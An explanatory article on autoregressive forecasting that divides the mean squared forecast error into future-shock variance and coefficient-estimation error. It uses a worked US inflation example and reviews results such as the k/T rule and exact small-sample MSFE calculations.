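# Autoregressive forecast error: future shocks and errors in estimated coefficients

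## Forecasting a series from its own past

An autoregression is a statistical model that forecasts a series from its own past values. To forecast next quarter's inflation, for example, the model takes the latest quarterly figure, or the latest few, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and adds the results to a constant. Economists use autoregressions to forecast inflation and output growth, often as a benchmark for more complicated models. Climate scientists and radar engineers use them too.

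Even an autoregression of exactly the right form will produce forecast errors. Next quarter's figure depends partly on events that past figures do not reflect. The coefficients are also uncertain because the forecaster has to estimate them from limited past data.

### The model and its estimation

Write Y(t) for the value of the series at date t. An autoregression of order p, or AR(p), has the form

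Y(t) = β₀ + β₁Y(t−1) + β₂Y(t−2) + … + βₚY(t−p) + u(t)

The earlier values on the right are the lags, and p is the number of them. The constant β₀ is the intercept, and the other βs are the weights on the lags. These coefficients need not have a causal meaning. According to *Introduction to Time Series Regression and Forecasting*, the lecture slides for the time-series chapter of Stock and Watson's *Introduction to Econometrics*, forecasting and estimating causal effects are quite different objectives, and a lag belongs in a forecasting model if it helps to predict.

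The last term, u(t), is the shock, often called the innovation. *Fundamental Concepts of Time-Series Econometrics*, a chapter of university course notes, defines it as the part of the current value that the history of the series cannot predict. Its average, given all earlier values of Y, is therefore zero. Shocks at different dates are also uncorrelated, because last period's shock equals last period's value minus a weighted sum of earlier values, which makes it part of the history that cannot help predict the current shock. The shocks have variance σ², which is constant over time in the simplest formulas.

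The forecaster can't observe the βs, so they have to be estimated, usually by least squares. The least-squares estimates, b₀, b₁, …, bₚ, minimize the sum of squared differences between each value in the sample and its prediction from the p values before it. With one lag, b₁ is the sample covariance between Y(t) and Y(t−1) divided by the sample variance of Y(t−1), and b₀ makes the differences average zero. An AR(p) has k = p + 1 coefficients, counting the intercept. The sample size T is the number of dates whose values the regression tries to match. It excludes the p values before the first of those dates, which are used only as lags.

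### Forecasts, residuals and the size of a miss

Suppose the data end at date T and the task is to forecast the next value with an AR(1). Two forecasts are worth keeping apart:

- with the true coefficients, Y*(T+1) = β₀ + β₁Y(T)
- with the estimated coefficients, Ŷ(T+1) = b₀ + b₁Y(T)

In practice, a forecaster can make only the forecast that uses estimated coefficients. The forecast Y*(T+1) uses the true coefficients and the series' past, so its error is exactly the shock u(T+1). *Introduction to Time Series Regression and Forecasting*, an online chapter with R code and the same title as the slides, calls the best possible forecast from past data the oracle forecast. In an autoregression, the oracle forecast is Y*(T+1).

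The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast someone could have made at time T, or Y(T+1) − Ŷ(T+1). For example, *Autoregressions*, a section of an online econometrics textbook, fits an AR(1) to US output growth from 1962 to 2012. The estimated intercept is 1.995 and the weight on the previous quarter's growth is 0.338. Growth in the last quarter of 2012 was about 0.15%, so the forecast for the first quarter of 2013 is 1.995 + 0.338 × 0.15, or roughly 2.0%. Actual growth was about 1.1%, so the forecast error was −0.9 percentage points.

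A residual, like a forecast error, is an actual value minus the value that the estimated equation gives. But a residual belongs to a date inside the sample, so its actual value helped to determine the coefficients, whereas a forecast error belongs to a date outside the sample. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a set of lecture slides on time series, points out that fitted values inside the sample are often not true forecasts, because the estimation used all the data, including later dates. Least squares also chooses the coefficients to keep the squared residuals small, which it cannot do for errors outside the sample. Residuals therefore tend to understate the size of a model's forecast errors.

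One forecast error reveals little about a method, since a poor forecast can land close by luck. The usual yardstick is the mean squared forecast error, or MSFE:

MSFE = E[(Y(T+1) − Ŷ(T+1))²]

Here E is the average over both the possible next values and the possible samples used for estimation. The root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) is the square root of the MSFE. It measures the size of a typical forecast error in the units of the series, which are percentage points for inflation.

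Squaring the errors stops misses in opposite directions from cancelling. It also makes a miss of two points count four times as much as a miss of one, which suits a user for whom large errors do disproportionate harm. A user whose losses grow in proportion to the miss might prefer the average absolute error. Squaring also makes the conditional mean, the average of the next value given the past, the forecast with the smallest MSFE. In an autoregression, the conditional mean is the formula with the true coefficients. No forecast from the past of the series can have an MSFE below σ². When errors come from unrelated sources, their average squares add, so the MSFE can be divided into a part due to the shock and a part due to the coefficients.

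### Stationary, unit-root and explosive series

A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelations (its correlations with its own lags) do not change over time. *Introduction to time series* (De Haan, 2017) uses a stricter definition, in which the whole joint distribution stays the same. Under either definition, the past is a fair guide to the future.

With one lag, the coefficient β₁ determines how the effect of a shock changes over time. If a one-unit shock hits the series and no other shocks follow, its effect is β₁ after one period, β₁² after two, and so on.

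With β₁ = 0.5, the effect of a shock halves each period and soon becomes negligible. The series keeps returning toward a fixed mean, β₀/(1 − β₁), and its variance stays finite. The variance of Y(t) is β₁² times the variance of Y(t−1), plus σ². Stationarity requires the two variances to be equal, so each is σ²/(1 − β₁²), which here is about 1.33σ².

When β₁ = 1, a shock never fades. Each value is the previous value plus a new shock, plus the intercept if there is one. This is a random walk, and economists say it has a unit root. It has no fixed mean to return to, and each new shock adds σ² to its variance. The logarithm of a stock price roughly follows a random walk.

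If β₁ = 1.05, the effect of a shock grows by 5% each period and doubles in a little over 14 periods. Such a series is called explosive. Few series can behave this way for long, though some may for a while.

The table follows the three cases from a fixed starting value.

| β₁ | Type of series | Effect of a one-unit shock after 5 periods | After 20 periods | Variance of the series after 20 periods |
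|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stationary | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 1.33σ² |
| 1 | Unit root | 1 | 1 | 20σ² |
| 1.05 | Explosive | 1.28 | 2.65 | 58.9σ² |

Coefficients of 1 and 1.05 may be hard to distinguish in a modest sample, yet after 20 periods the variances differ by a factor of nearly three. With several lags the calculation is longer, but the series still has a unit root if the lag coefficients add up to exactly 1.

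### The change in US inflation, 1962 to 2004

Stock and Watson's teaching material has an example small enough to work by hand. The series to forecast is the change in US inflation from one quarter to the next, in percentage points. Inflation is the quarterly growth of the consumer price index at an annual rate, calculated as 400 times the change in the index's logarithm. The sample runs from the first quarter of 1962 to the last quarter of 2004, so it has T = 172 quarters.

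The example uses the change in inflation because inflation itself is so persistent. The correlation between one quarter's inflation and the next is 0.84, and a standard test rejects a unit root at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. Least squares tends to estimate the coefficient of such a persistent series too close to zero. The changes are much less persistent. Their first autocorrelation is −0.26 in de Haan's calculation, so a rise in inflation tends to be partly reversed the next quarter.

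An AR(1) for the change in inflation, with coefficient β₁, is equivalent to an AR(2) for inflation itself, with coefficients 1 + β₁ and −β₁. These coefficients sum to 1 for any β₁, so modelling the change assumes that inflation has a unit root.

These are the least-squares estimates, with standard errors in brackets:

| | AR(1) | AR(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.017 (0.127) | 0.022 (0.118) |
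| First lag | −0.238 (0.097) | −0.258 (0.093) |
| Second lag | | −0.322 (0.081) |
| Third lag | | 0.158 (0.084) |
| Fourth lag | | −0.030 (0.093) |
| Coefficients estimated, k | 2 | 5 |
| R² | 0.056 | 0.204 |

The R² is the share of in-sample variation that the lags account for. With one lag, it is very small. Adding three more lags raises it to about a fifth, and a joint test rejects the hypothesis that their coefficients are all zero (p < 0.001). Most of the quarter-to-quarter movement in inflation remains unpredictable in both models.

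The only other inputs needed to forecast the first quarter of 2005 are the latest changes. The last row below shows the outcome, which a forecaster at the end of 2004 would not have had. Differences of 0.01 between the columns come from rounding.

| Quarter | Inflation (%) | Change in inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q1 | 3.81 | 2.94 |
| 2004 Q2 | 4.34 | 0.53 |
| 2004 Q3 | 1.62 | −2.71 |
| 2004 Q4 | 3.51 | 1.88 |
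| 2005 Q1 | 2.37 | −1.14 |

The AR(1) needs just the latest change:

0.017 − 0.238 × 1.88 = −0.43

Inflation was 3.51% in the last quarter of 2004, so the model's forecast for the next quarter is 3.51 − 0.43, or about 3.1%. The AR(4) needs all four changes from 2004, the most recent first:

0.022 − 0.258 × 1.88 − 0.322 × (−2.71) + 0.158 × 0.53 − 0.030 × 2.94
= 0.022 − 0.485 + 0.873 + 0.084 − 0.088
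= 0.41

That gives an inflation forecast of about 3.9%. The two models predict changes in opposite directions because inflation fell steeply in the third quarter of 2004. The AR(4) has a negative weight on the second lag, so it predicts a rise two quarters after that fall. The AR(1) uses only the first lag, so the fall doesn't enter its forecast.

Inflation actually fell by 1.14 points. De Haan calculates the forecast error as −1.14 − (−0.43) = −0.71 for the AR(1) and −1.14 − 0.41 = −1.55 for the AR(4). The AR(4) fit the 43 years of data better but had the larger error in the first quarter after them. One quarter is not enough to rank the two models, but it shows that a good in-sample fit does not guarantee that any single forecast will be accurate.

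For the last quarter of 2004, the AR(1) equation gives a change of 0.017 − 0.238 × (−2.71) = 0.66. The actual change was 1.88, which leaves a difference of 1.22. This is a residual, not a forecast error, because the 1.88 was among the 172 values used to estimate the coefficients. It is larger than the model's forecast error one quarter later.

The 95% confidence interval for the AR(1) slope runs from −0.43 to −0.05. With the intercept held at its estimate, slopes in that range give forecasts for early 2005 between −0.79 and −0.07. In an older version of the slides, also called *Introduction to Time Series Regression and Forecasting*, the sample has 152 observations and stops at the end of 1999, and the AR(1) slope is −0.211. Using the older coefficients with the 2004 data moves the AR(1) forecast from −0.43 to −0.38 and the AR(4) forecast from 0.41 to 0.49. These shifts are small compared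 with the misses of 0.71 and 1.55, but they probably understate the uncertainty in the coefficients because the two samples share most of their quarters.

We can't divide the error of −0.71 exactly into the shock and the effect of errors in the estimated coefficients, because we don't know the true coefficients. But we can use theory to work out how much each contributes to the size of the error on average, over many possible samples and many possible next quarters.

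## How the forecast error divides into future shock and coefficient error

Any one-step forecast error is the sum of the next shock and the effect of errors in the estimated coefficients. If the data used to make the forecast do not help predict the shock, the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is the sum of the mean squares of these two parts.

### The error of a single forecast

With one lag, subtracting the forecast, b₀ + b₁Y(T), from the actual value, β₀ + β₁Y(T) + u(T+1), gives

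Y(T+1) − Ŷ(T+1) = u(T+1) − [(b₀ − β₀) + (b₁ − β₁)Y(T)]

An intercept that is too high raises every forecast by the same amount. An error in the slope changes the forecast in proportion to the latest value, Y(T).

With more lags it is easier to collect everything into lists. Let x(T) be the list 1, Y(T), Y(T−1), …, Y(T−p+1), where the 1 goes with the intercept. Let β be the matching list of k true coefficients and b the list of estimates. The notation x(T)'β means that each item in x(T) multiplies its coefficient and the products are added up. Then

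Y(T+1) = x(T)'β + u(T+1)

Ŷ(T+1) = x(T)'b

Y(T+1) − Ŷ(T+1) = u(T+1) − x(T)'(b − β)

The difference d = x(T)'(b − β) is the forecast with estimated coefficients minus the oracle forecast, so the forecast error is u(T+1) − d.

The AR(1) forecast of the change in US inflation in early 2005 was −0.43 and the actual change was −1.14, so the forecast error was −0.71. This error equals the future shock plus the error from the estimated coefficients, whatever the true coefficients are. The table shows the split for two possible pairs of true coefficients, both with slopes inside the 95% confidence interval.

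| Supposed true intercept and slope | Oracle forecast | Shock, u | Effect of coefficient error, d | Forecast error, u − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and −0.30 | −0.51 | −0.63 | 0.08 | −0.71 |
| 0 and −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.95 | −0.24 | −0.71 |

In the first row, coefficient error slightly increases the forecast error. In the second, it offsets a quarter of the shock. So coefficient error can improve a particular forecast by chance, but not on average.

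### Squaring and averaging

Squaring the forecast error gives three pieces:

(u − d)² = u² − 2ud + d²

Averaging each piece gives the MSFE:

MSFE = E[u²] − 2E[ud] + E[d²]

The average of u² is σ². The middle piece is the cross term, and it is zero for the following reason. Fix one possible history of the series up to date T. That history determines the estimates b and the lags x(T), so d is now just a number. Many different shocks could come next, and the average of ud over all of them is d times the average shock. The average shock is zero whatever the history, so the average of ud is zero for this history and for every other one. Averaging over histories leaves it at zero. What remains is

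MSFE = σ² + E[(x(T)'(b − β))²]

The mean squared forecast error is the sum of a shock term, σ², and a coefficient term. The coefficient term is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and the mean squared forecast error can't be less than σ².

The argument requires the averages to be finite, but it does not require normally distributed shocks, a large sample or a stationary series. The variance of the shocks may change over time, in which case σ² is its average. The estimate b can come from least squares or any other method that uses only past data. Hansen (2012) concludes in the lecture slides *Advanced Time Series and Forecasting* that once the forecaster has chosen a model, the choice of estimator affects the MSFE only through the coefficient term.

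The two terms have several names in the literature. *Forecast Basics*, part of the manual for the statistics package EViews, calls them residual (or innovation) uncertainty and coefficient uncertainty, and describes residual uncertainty as usually the largest source of error. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2012) call them characteristic error and estimation error in *Finite sample forecasting with estimated temporally aggregated linear processes*.

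The MSFE is the sum of the shock variance and the coefficient term, so the RMSFE is less than the sum of their square roots. Suppose the shock has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points and the square root of the coefficient term is 0.5 points. The MSFE is then 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, and the RMSFE is 1.58 points. The coefficient term accounts for 10% of the MSFE, but removing it would lower the RMSFE by only 5%, to 1.5 points. If the square root of the coefficient term were 1 point, the RMSFE would be 1.80 points. Doubling the typical effect of coefficient error would therefore nearly quadruple what it adds to the RMSFE, from 0.08 to 0.30 points.

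### When the cross term does not vanish

The proof relies on a shock with mean zero given the past, a correct model, and coefficients estimated from the past alone.

The MSFE can differ from the sum of the two terms even if the shock is uncorrelated with each past value. Least-squares estimates involve products and ratios of past values, so d is a nonlinear function of the history. Such a shock could still tend to be negative after histories that make d positive. Forecasts would then be too high when the series came in unexpectedly low, and the MSFE would exceed the sum. If the shock instead tended to be positive when d was positive, the MSFE would fall short of the sum. Hansen lists the usual assumptions about the errors of an autoregression, from full independence down to mere lack of correlation, and warns that they are convenient for analysis but unlikely to be true.

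A related problem arises when the model is wrong, for example when the series depends on two lags and the forecaster fits only one. β then represents the best one-lag approximation, and the "shock" left over from it includes the effect of the missing lag. This leftover is uncorrelated with the lag in the model, but it may be correlated with older values, which were used to compute b, so the cross term may not be zero. The leftover also has a larger variance than the true shock, and this extra variance adds a third term, model error, to the MSFE.

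The premise about past data fails if the value to be forecast is in the estimation sample. Least squares fits the coefficients partly to that value, so a positive shock tends to go with a positive d. The cross term, −2E[ud], is then negative, which makes the measured errors too small.

This mistake is impossible when forecasting a real future date, but an analyst testing a method on old data might easily make it by estimating the model once on the full sample and then "forecasting" dates inside it. The usual way to avoid this look-ahead bias, as *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* describes, is to re-estimate the coefficients at each date using only the data up to that point. Even then, outcomes from the test period can influence the forecasts, for example if the analyst chose four lags because four lags had forecast well over that period.

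### Residuals have the opposite bias

Residuals are the extreme case of this failure, since every one of them belongs to a date that helped to determine the coefficients. The algebra starts in the same way. For a date t in the sample, write d(t) for x(t−1)'(b − β). The residual is u(t) − d(t), and the mean squared residual is

(1/T)Σu(t)² − (2/T)Σu(t)d(t) + (1/T)Σd(t)²

This time the middle piece does not vanish. Least squares chooses b so that the residuals are uncorrelated, within the sample, with every lag in the model, and so that they average zero. It follows that the sum of [u(t) − d(t)]d(t) is exactly zero, or

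Σu(t)d(t) = Σd(t)²

Substituting this into the expression above leaves

mean squared residual = (1/T)Σu(t)² − (1/T)Σd(t)²

Out of sample, the average of d² is added to σ², but in the sample it is subtracted. This is because the errors in the coefficients allowed the equation to fit some of the random shocks in the sample.

Each estimated coefficient lets the equation fit about σ² worth of squared shocks, so Σd(t)² averages about kσ² in a large stationary sample with constant shock variance. The coefficient term for the next date averages about σ²k/T. This gives

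mean squared residual ≈ σ²(1 − k/T)

MSFE ≈ σ²(1 + k/T)

The gap is 2kσ²/T, which Hansen (2010) derives for one-step forecasts under the same conditions in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*. The gap is larger if large shocks tend to occur when the lags are far from their usual values, because those dates influence least squares most. In slides from 2012, Hansen calls the assumption of constant variance "empirically unsound".

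For the AR(4) model of US inflation, the gap between the typical residual and the typical forecast error is small. The standard error of the regression (SER), which estimates σ, is 1.54 percentage points. It corrects for the number of coefficients, k, by dividing the sum of squared residuals by T − k instead of T. With k = 5 and T = 172, the root mean squared residual is 1.52 points and the approximate RMSFE is 1.56. With only 20 quarters of data, the formulas would give a mean squared residual of 0.75σ² and an MSFE of 1.25σ², which is two-thirds higher. The approximation is rough in such a small sample, but the residuals would clearly understate future errors.

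Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, work out an exact version for a regression with fixed predictors and normal errors of variance 1. On average, the estimated model's sum of squared errors is lower than the true model's by k on the data used for estimation and higher by k on a fresh set of outcomes.

They then ask how easily trying many models could mislead a forecaster. Their simulations use 50 observations and predictors with no real value. A single model with four predictors has a 5% chance of lowering the in-sample sum of squares by 9.49 or more. To have the same chance of an equally large improvement out of sample, a forecaster would need to try all 4,845 four-predictor models from a pool of 20 predictors. A complicated model that beats a simple one out of sample is therefore much more impressive than one that only fits better in sample, though a long enough search can still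 produce a false success.

### Shocks depend on the information used

Information from outside the series may help predict the shock in an autoregression. For example, unemployment figures may help predict a rise in inflation that a forecast from past inflation alone would miss.

Let v be the shock relative to a larger set of information, which includes the series' own past and some other predictors. The original shock is then the part that the extra information predicts, plus v. These parts are uncorrelated, by the same argument that removed the cross term, so

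variance of u = variance of the newly predictable part + variance of v

Adding predictors can never increase the shock variance when the coefficients are known, but it can make forecasts worse when they have to be estimated, because each new predictor adds another coefficient to estimate.

Stock and Watson's slides, *Introduction to Time Series Regression and Forecasting*, add four lags of the unemployment rate to the AR(4) model of inflation. This lowers the SER from 1.54 to 1.39 points and the estimated shock variance by about 18%, from 2.38 to 1.94, but raises the number of coefficients from five to nine. Multiplying each variance by 1 + k/T gives approximate MSFEs of 2.45 and 2.04, so the drop in shock variance is much larger than the added error from estimating four more coefficients. The comparison assumes that inflation and unemployment stay related as they were between 1962 and 2004.

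Adding predictors can change a forecast a great deal while reducing the estimated MSFE only a little. Hansen forecasts US output growth for the second quarter of 2012. A model with two lags of growth gives 2.65%. Adding two interest-rate spreads and housing starts lowers the forecast to 1.3%, but the estimated MSFE falls only from 10.5 to 10.0. Growth of 2% would have been disappointing relative to the first forecast but better than expected under the second.

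Financial series may contain more of this hidden predictability. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, divide the out-of-sample error into estimation error and "irreducible noise", the same split as above. They calculate a lower bound on how much of a series is predictable in principle from a given set of signals. The bound is 10% for the AR(1) residuals of the US Treasury bill rate, and their best nonlinear model predicts about 10% of the variation out of sample. The bound exceeds 30% for many valuation ratios and credit spreads, but conventional linear methods fail to detect this predictability.

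The Treasury bill result is the more convincing of the two because a model actually made the forecasts. The bound assumes that the noise is independent of the signals at every date, including later ones. This assumption is doubtful for financial data, where a surprise in prices today changes tomorrow's valuation ratios.

Still, when a model has nearly as many coefficients as observations, or more, its coefficient term can remain large even in a big sample, so poor forecasts don't show that the series is unpredictable. In the data of Chen and colleagues, the models forecast stock market returns worse than a constant forecast of zero would, but the bound puts the share that is predictable in principle at 20% or more.

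### The same series or an independent copy

The cross term vanishes even though the same data supply both b and x(T). But their dependence makes the coefficient term harder to calculate. In an AR(1) without an intercept, that term is

E[Y(T)²(b₁ − β₁)²]

In practice, the latest value Y(T) is both the last observation in the estimation sample and the starting point for the forecast, so it is not independent of the coefficient error b₁ − β₁. If it were, E[Y(T)²(b₁ − β₁)²] would equal E[Y(T)²] times E[(b₁ − β₁)²]. The first factor is a property of the series, and the second is the mean squared error of the estimate, which statisticians know how to approximate.

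Early theory avoided the problem by assuming two series. Bhansali (1978), in *Linear Prediction by Autoregressive Model Fitting in the Time Domain*, estimates the coefficients from one series and uses them to forecast another, which is independent of the first but has the same statistical properties. Godet (2018), in *Prediction of long memory processes on same-realisation*, explains that this assumption is appealing because it reduces a forecasting problem to one of estimating coefficients, but objects that a practitioner rarely has two such series.

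The assumption nevertheless supported some influential results. In 1980, Ritei Shibata used it to show that Akaike's information criterion, a common rule for choosing the number of lags, is as good as any other selection rule in large samples when the true process has infinitely many lags. It was unclear whether this result applied to forecasting the next value of the observed series.

Ching-Kang Ing and Ching-Zong Wei call this realistic case same-realization prediction. In *On same-realization prediction in an infinite-order autoregressive process* (2003), they derive a large-sample formula for the MSFE in excess of σ². A major obstacle was that the lags in some samples might be so nearly redundant that the least-squares coefficients become enormous. Even if rare, such samples could dominate an average of squared errors, but Ing and Wei prove that this does not happen under their conditions.

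The resulting formula has one part for error in the coefficients, approximately σ² times the number of lags divided by the sample size, and another for the lags that the model omits. In *Order Selection for Same-Realization Predictions in Autoregressive Processes*, Ing and Wei (2005) show that the same formula approximates the error whether the forecast is for the observed series or an independent copy. This holds for every number of lags up to a maximum, which may increase with the sample size but more slowly than its square root. They also show that Akaike's criterion remains optimal in large samples when the forecast is for the observed series.

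The agreement makes sense for a stationary series whose correlations fade quickly. Only the last few of the T dates used to estimate b are closely related to x(T). Leaving them out would hardly change b, and the remaining data are nearly independent of x(T). Hansen (2008), in *Least-squares forecast averaging*, relies on the same near-independence to approximate the MSFE in large stationary samples. The argument is weaker if correlations fade slowly. Godet finds that the formula still applies to certain stationary series with very persistent correlations, but under stricter limits on the number of lags relative to the sample size.

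Ing and Wei warn against assuming the agreement always holds, citing an earlier result of Ing's for an AR(1) fitted to a random walk. In large samples, the coefficient term for the observed series is only 2/13.2859, or about 15%, of the term for an independent copy. A random walk that ends far from its starting point has usually covered a wide range, which makes its coefficient easy to estimate precisely. Large values of Y(T) therefore tend to coincide with small coefficient errors. An independent copy can end at a large value even if the series used for estimation covered a narrow range.

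## How large the coefficient error is in a stable series

For a stationary series and a large sample, the one-step MSFE is about σ²(1 + k/T), so each estimated coefficient adds about σ²/T. Taking the square root gives

RMSFE ≈ σ√(1 + k/T)

### Why each coefficient adds σ²/T

Take an AR(1) without an intercept, Y(t) = β₁Y(t−1) + u(t). The least-squares estimate is the sum of Y(t−1)Y(t) over the sample, divided by the sum of Y(t−1)². Replacing Y(t) with β₁Y(t−1) + u(t) gives the error in the estimate:

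b₁ − β₁ = ΣY(t−1)u(t) / ΣY(t−1)²

Let V be the variance of the series, which equals σ²/(1 − β₁²). If the shocks are independent, each of the T products in the numerator has mean zero and variance σ²V. The products are uncorrelated with each other, so their sum has variance Tσ²V. The denominator is close to TV in a large sample. The variance of the estimate is therefore about

Tσ²V / (TV)² = σ²/(TV) = (1 − β₁²)/T

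The coefficient term is the average of Y(T)²(b₁ − β₁)². In a large stationary sample the two factors are nearly independent, so this average is about

V × σ²/(TV) = σ²/T

A series that varies more gives a more precise estimate of its coefficient, but the forecast multiplies the remaining error by a larger value, so the variance of the series cancels out. The table shows this for T = 100.

| β₁ | Variance of b₁ | Variance of the series | Coefficient term |
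|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 1.00σ² | 0.01σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.0075 | 1.33σ² | 0.01σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.0019 | 5.26σ² | 0.01σ² |

The ratio of the coefficient term to the shock term is 1/T in every row, whatever the value of σ². Doubling every shock doubles every value of the series but leaves the estimate b₁ unchanged, so both parts of the forecast error double and their ratio stays the same.

The same argument works for k coefficients. The items in x(T) are usually correlated, but we can replace them with k uncorrelated combinations, each with a mean square of 1, without changing the forecasts. Each new coefficient then has an error variance of about σ²/T and adds about that much to the coefficient term, for a total of about kσ²/T. In matrix notation, let M be the average of x(T)x(T)'. The estimates have a variance matrix of about σ²M⁻¹/T, so the coefficient term is about σ²/T times the trace (the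 sum of the diagonal entries) of MM⁻¹, which is the k × k identity matrix and has a trace of k.

The simplest case has only an intercept. The values of the series are independent draws around an unknown mean, and the forecast is the sample average. The average has variance σ²/T, so the MSFE is exactly σ²(1 + 1/T).

Because the true coefficients do not appear in the formula, estimating a lag whose true coefficient is zero adds as much error as estimating a useful one.

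The shocks need not be normally distributed. Bao (2007), in *Finite-Sample Properties of Forecasts from the Stationary First-Order Autoregressive Model*, shows that non-normal shocks leave the MSFE of an AR(1) forecast unchanged up to terms of order 1/T^1.5, which are smaller than the coefficient term in a large sample. But the k/T rule assumes that the shocks have constant variance. It is also an average over possible latest values of the series, and the coefficient term can be much larger when the latest value is unusual.

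### How much data is enough

When k/T is small, the RMSFE exceeds σ by a fraction of about k/(2T). The table gives the sample sizes at which this excess reaches various levels. The last three columns are for models with an intercept.

| Observations per coefficient, T/k | RMSFE above σ | T for an AR(1) | T for an AR(4) | T for an AR(12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0% | 100 | 250 | 650 |
| 20 | 2.5% | 40 | 100 | 260 |
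| 10 | 4.9% | 20 | 50 | 130 |
| 5 | 9.5% | 10 | 25 | 65 |

A forecaster who ignores coefficient error understates the RMSFE by about 1% with 50 observations per coefficient, 5% with ten and nearly 10% with five. The AR(4) model of US inflation has five coefficients estimated from 172 quarters, so its RMSFE exceeds σ by only 1.4%. An AR(12) fitted to ten years of monthly data has 13 coefficients and 120 observations, so its RMSFE exceeds σ by about 5%.

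Coefficient error matters more in a vector autoregression. This model forecasts several series together, with one equation per series, and each equation contains lags of all the series. With seven variables and four lags, an equation has 7 × 4 = 28 lag coefficients plus an intercept, so k = 29. The whole system has 203 coefficients, but the one-step forecast of each variable uses only the 29 in its own equation. With 40 years of quarterly data, T = 160 and

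√(1 + 29/160) = 1.087

The vector autoregression's RMSFE is about 9% above σ. For an AR(4) fitted to just one of the variables, the excess would be 1.6%. The vector autoregression would therefore need a shock variance about 13% lower than the AR(4)'s to forecast that variable equally well.

Samaranayake and Hasza (1988), in *Properties of Predictors for Multivariate Autoregressive Models with Estimated Parameters*, derive the mean squared forecast error, up to terms of order 1/T, for stationary vector autoregressions with normal shocks. They estimate the coefficients from the same series they forecast, as a practitioner would.

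### When there are many coefficients relative to the sample

The k/T rule increasingly understates the coefficient error as k approaches T. The derivation replaced the sum of squared lags in the denominator with its average, but this sum varies from sample to sample, and dividing by a varying quantity gives a larger result on average than dividing by its mean. With many lags, the greater danger is that some combination of them hardly varies within the sample, so least squares estimates its coefficient very poorly.

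An exact formula exists for an ordinary regression without an intercept, in which the k regressors follow a joint normal distribution and are independent of the shocks and across dates. Suppose also that the shocks have constant variance. For a given set of regressors in the sample, least squares gives coefficient errors with variance matrix σ²(ΣxₜxₜT)⁻¹, where xₜ is the list of regressors at date t and the superscript T turns it into a row. For normal regressors, the average of the inverse matrix is M⁻¹/(T − k − 1), slightly larger than the M⁻¹/T used above. The coefficient term for a fresh observation is therefore

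σ²k/(T − k − 1)

The table compares the two formulas for T = 100.

| k | Coefficient term, k/T rule | Coefficient term, exact for independent regressors | RMSFE above σ, k/T rule | RMSFE above σ, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02σ² | 0.02σ² | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.11σ² | 5% | 5% |
| 25 | 0.25σ² | 0.34σ² | 12% | 16% |
| 50 | 0.50σ² | 1.02σ² | 22% | 42% |
| 80 | 0.80σ² | 4.21σ² | 34% | 128% |

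The coefficient term is as large as the shock term when k is about half of T. The coefficient term grows very quickly as k approaches T, and its average is infinite once k reaches T − 1.

For an autoregression, this formula is only a guide, because the regressors are past values of the series, which depend on past shocks, and the values used to make the forecast overlap with the estimation sample. It is still useful for large models, where the k/T rule may understate the error. For the seven-variable vector autoregression with four lags, the formula puts the RMSFE 11% above σ, compared with 9% under the k/T rule. With eight lags, k would be 57, and the excess would be 25%, compared with 16%.

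Sp, one of the rules for choosing lag length that Ing and Wei study, uses the same correction. It multiplies the squared standard error of the regression by 1 + k/(T − k − 1) and selects the model with the lowest result. They prove that in large samples the model it selects forecasts an infinite-order autoregression as well as the model Akaike's criterion selects.

### Exact results for short samples

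Hoque, Magnus and Pesaran (1988) calculated the MSFE for the AR(1) without an intercept, using no large-sample approximations. Magnus and Pesaran extended the work to the model with an intercept in *The Exact Multi-period Mean-square Forecast Error for the First-order Autoregressive Model* (1989). They assume independent normal shocks, express the squared error in terms of ratios of quadratic functions of the data, and find its average by numerical integration.

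Their samples have 10, 15 and 20 observations. The first observation in each is used only as a lag, so T is 9, 14 and 19. The table gives their one-step MSFE as a multiple of σ², for a series that is stationary from its first observation.

| β₁ | T = 9 | T = 14 | T = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1.285 | 1.170 | 1.120 |
| 0 | 1.278 | 1.160 | 1.113 |
| 0.4 | 1.314 | 1.176 | 1.123 |
| 0.8 | 1.378 | 1.222 | 1.155 |
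| 0.9 | 1.374 | 1.232 | 1.168 |
| 0.99 | 1.337 | 1.210 | 1.156 |
| k/T rule, any β₁ | 1.222 | 1.143 | 1.105 |

The k/T rule is too low in every case. When β₁ = 0.9 and T = 19, the true coefficient term is 0.168σ², about 60% larger than the rule's 0.105σ². But the shock term makes up most of the total, so the rule understates the RMSFE by less than 3%. With T = 9, the largest understatement in the table is about 6%. The rule is fairly accurate for the RMSFE of an AR(1) even with 20 observations.

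The exact MSFE also depends on β₁, unlike the approximation. Positive coefficients generally give larger errors than negative ones of the same size. The MSFE rises with β₁ over most of the positive range, then falls slightly when β₁ gets very close to 1. The formula for independent regressors doesn't vary with β₁ either. For T = 19, it gives about 1.12, which is slightly too high for β₁ = 0 and too low for β₁ = 0.9.

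That formula does give the correct condition for the average squared error to be finite. With two coefficients, the condition is that T is at least 4. Magnus and Pesaran prove that the one-step MSFE of their model is finite only with at least five observations, which also means T must be at least 4. In smaller samples, extremely poor estimates are common enough to make the average squared error infinite, though a typical forecast error would still be finite.

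Magnus and Pesaran find that estimating an intercept whose true value is zero raises the MSFE by roughly the amount theory predicts. For one-step-ahead forecasts, the increase is about σ² divided by the number of observations.

The start of the series matters most when β₁ is close to 1. In another set of calculations, the intercept and σ are both 1, and the first observation averages 1 instead of the long-run mean. With β₁ = 0.99, the long-run mean is 100, so the series begins far below it and tends to climb throughout the sample. For T = 9, this raises the MSFE from 1.34σ² to 1.55σ². With β₁ = 0.9 and T = 19, the same change lowers the MSFE only slightly, from 1.17σ² to 1.15σ².

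In 1969, Guy Orcutt and Herbert Winokur simulated forecasts from an AR(1) with an intercept, with 1,000 replications and only coefficients of zero or above. Their results broadly agree with the later exact values, but Magnus and Pesaran consider them not very trustworthy because there were so few replications. The average of 1,000 squared forecast errors has a standard error of about 0.05σ², nearly half the coefficient term for β₁ = 0 and T = 19.

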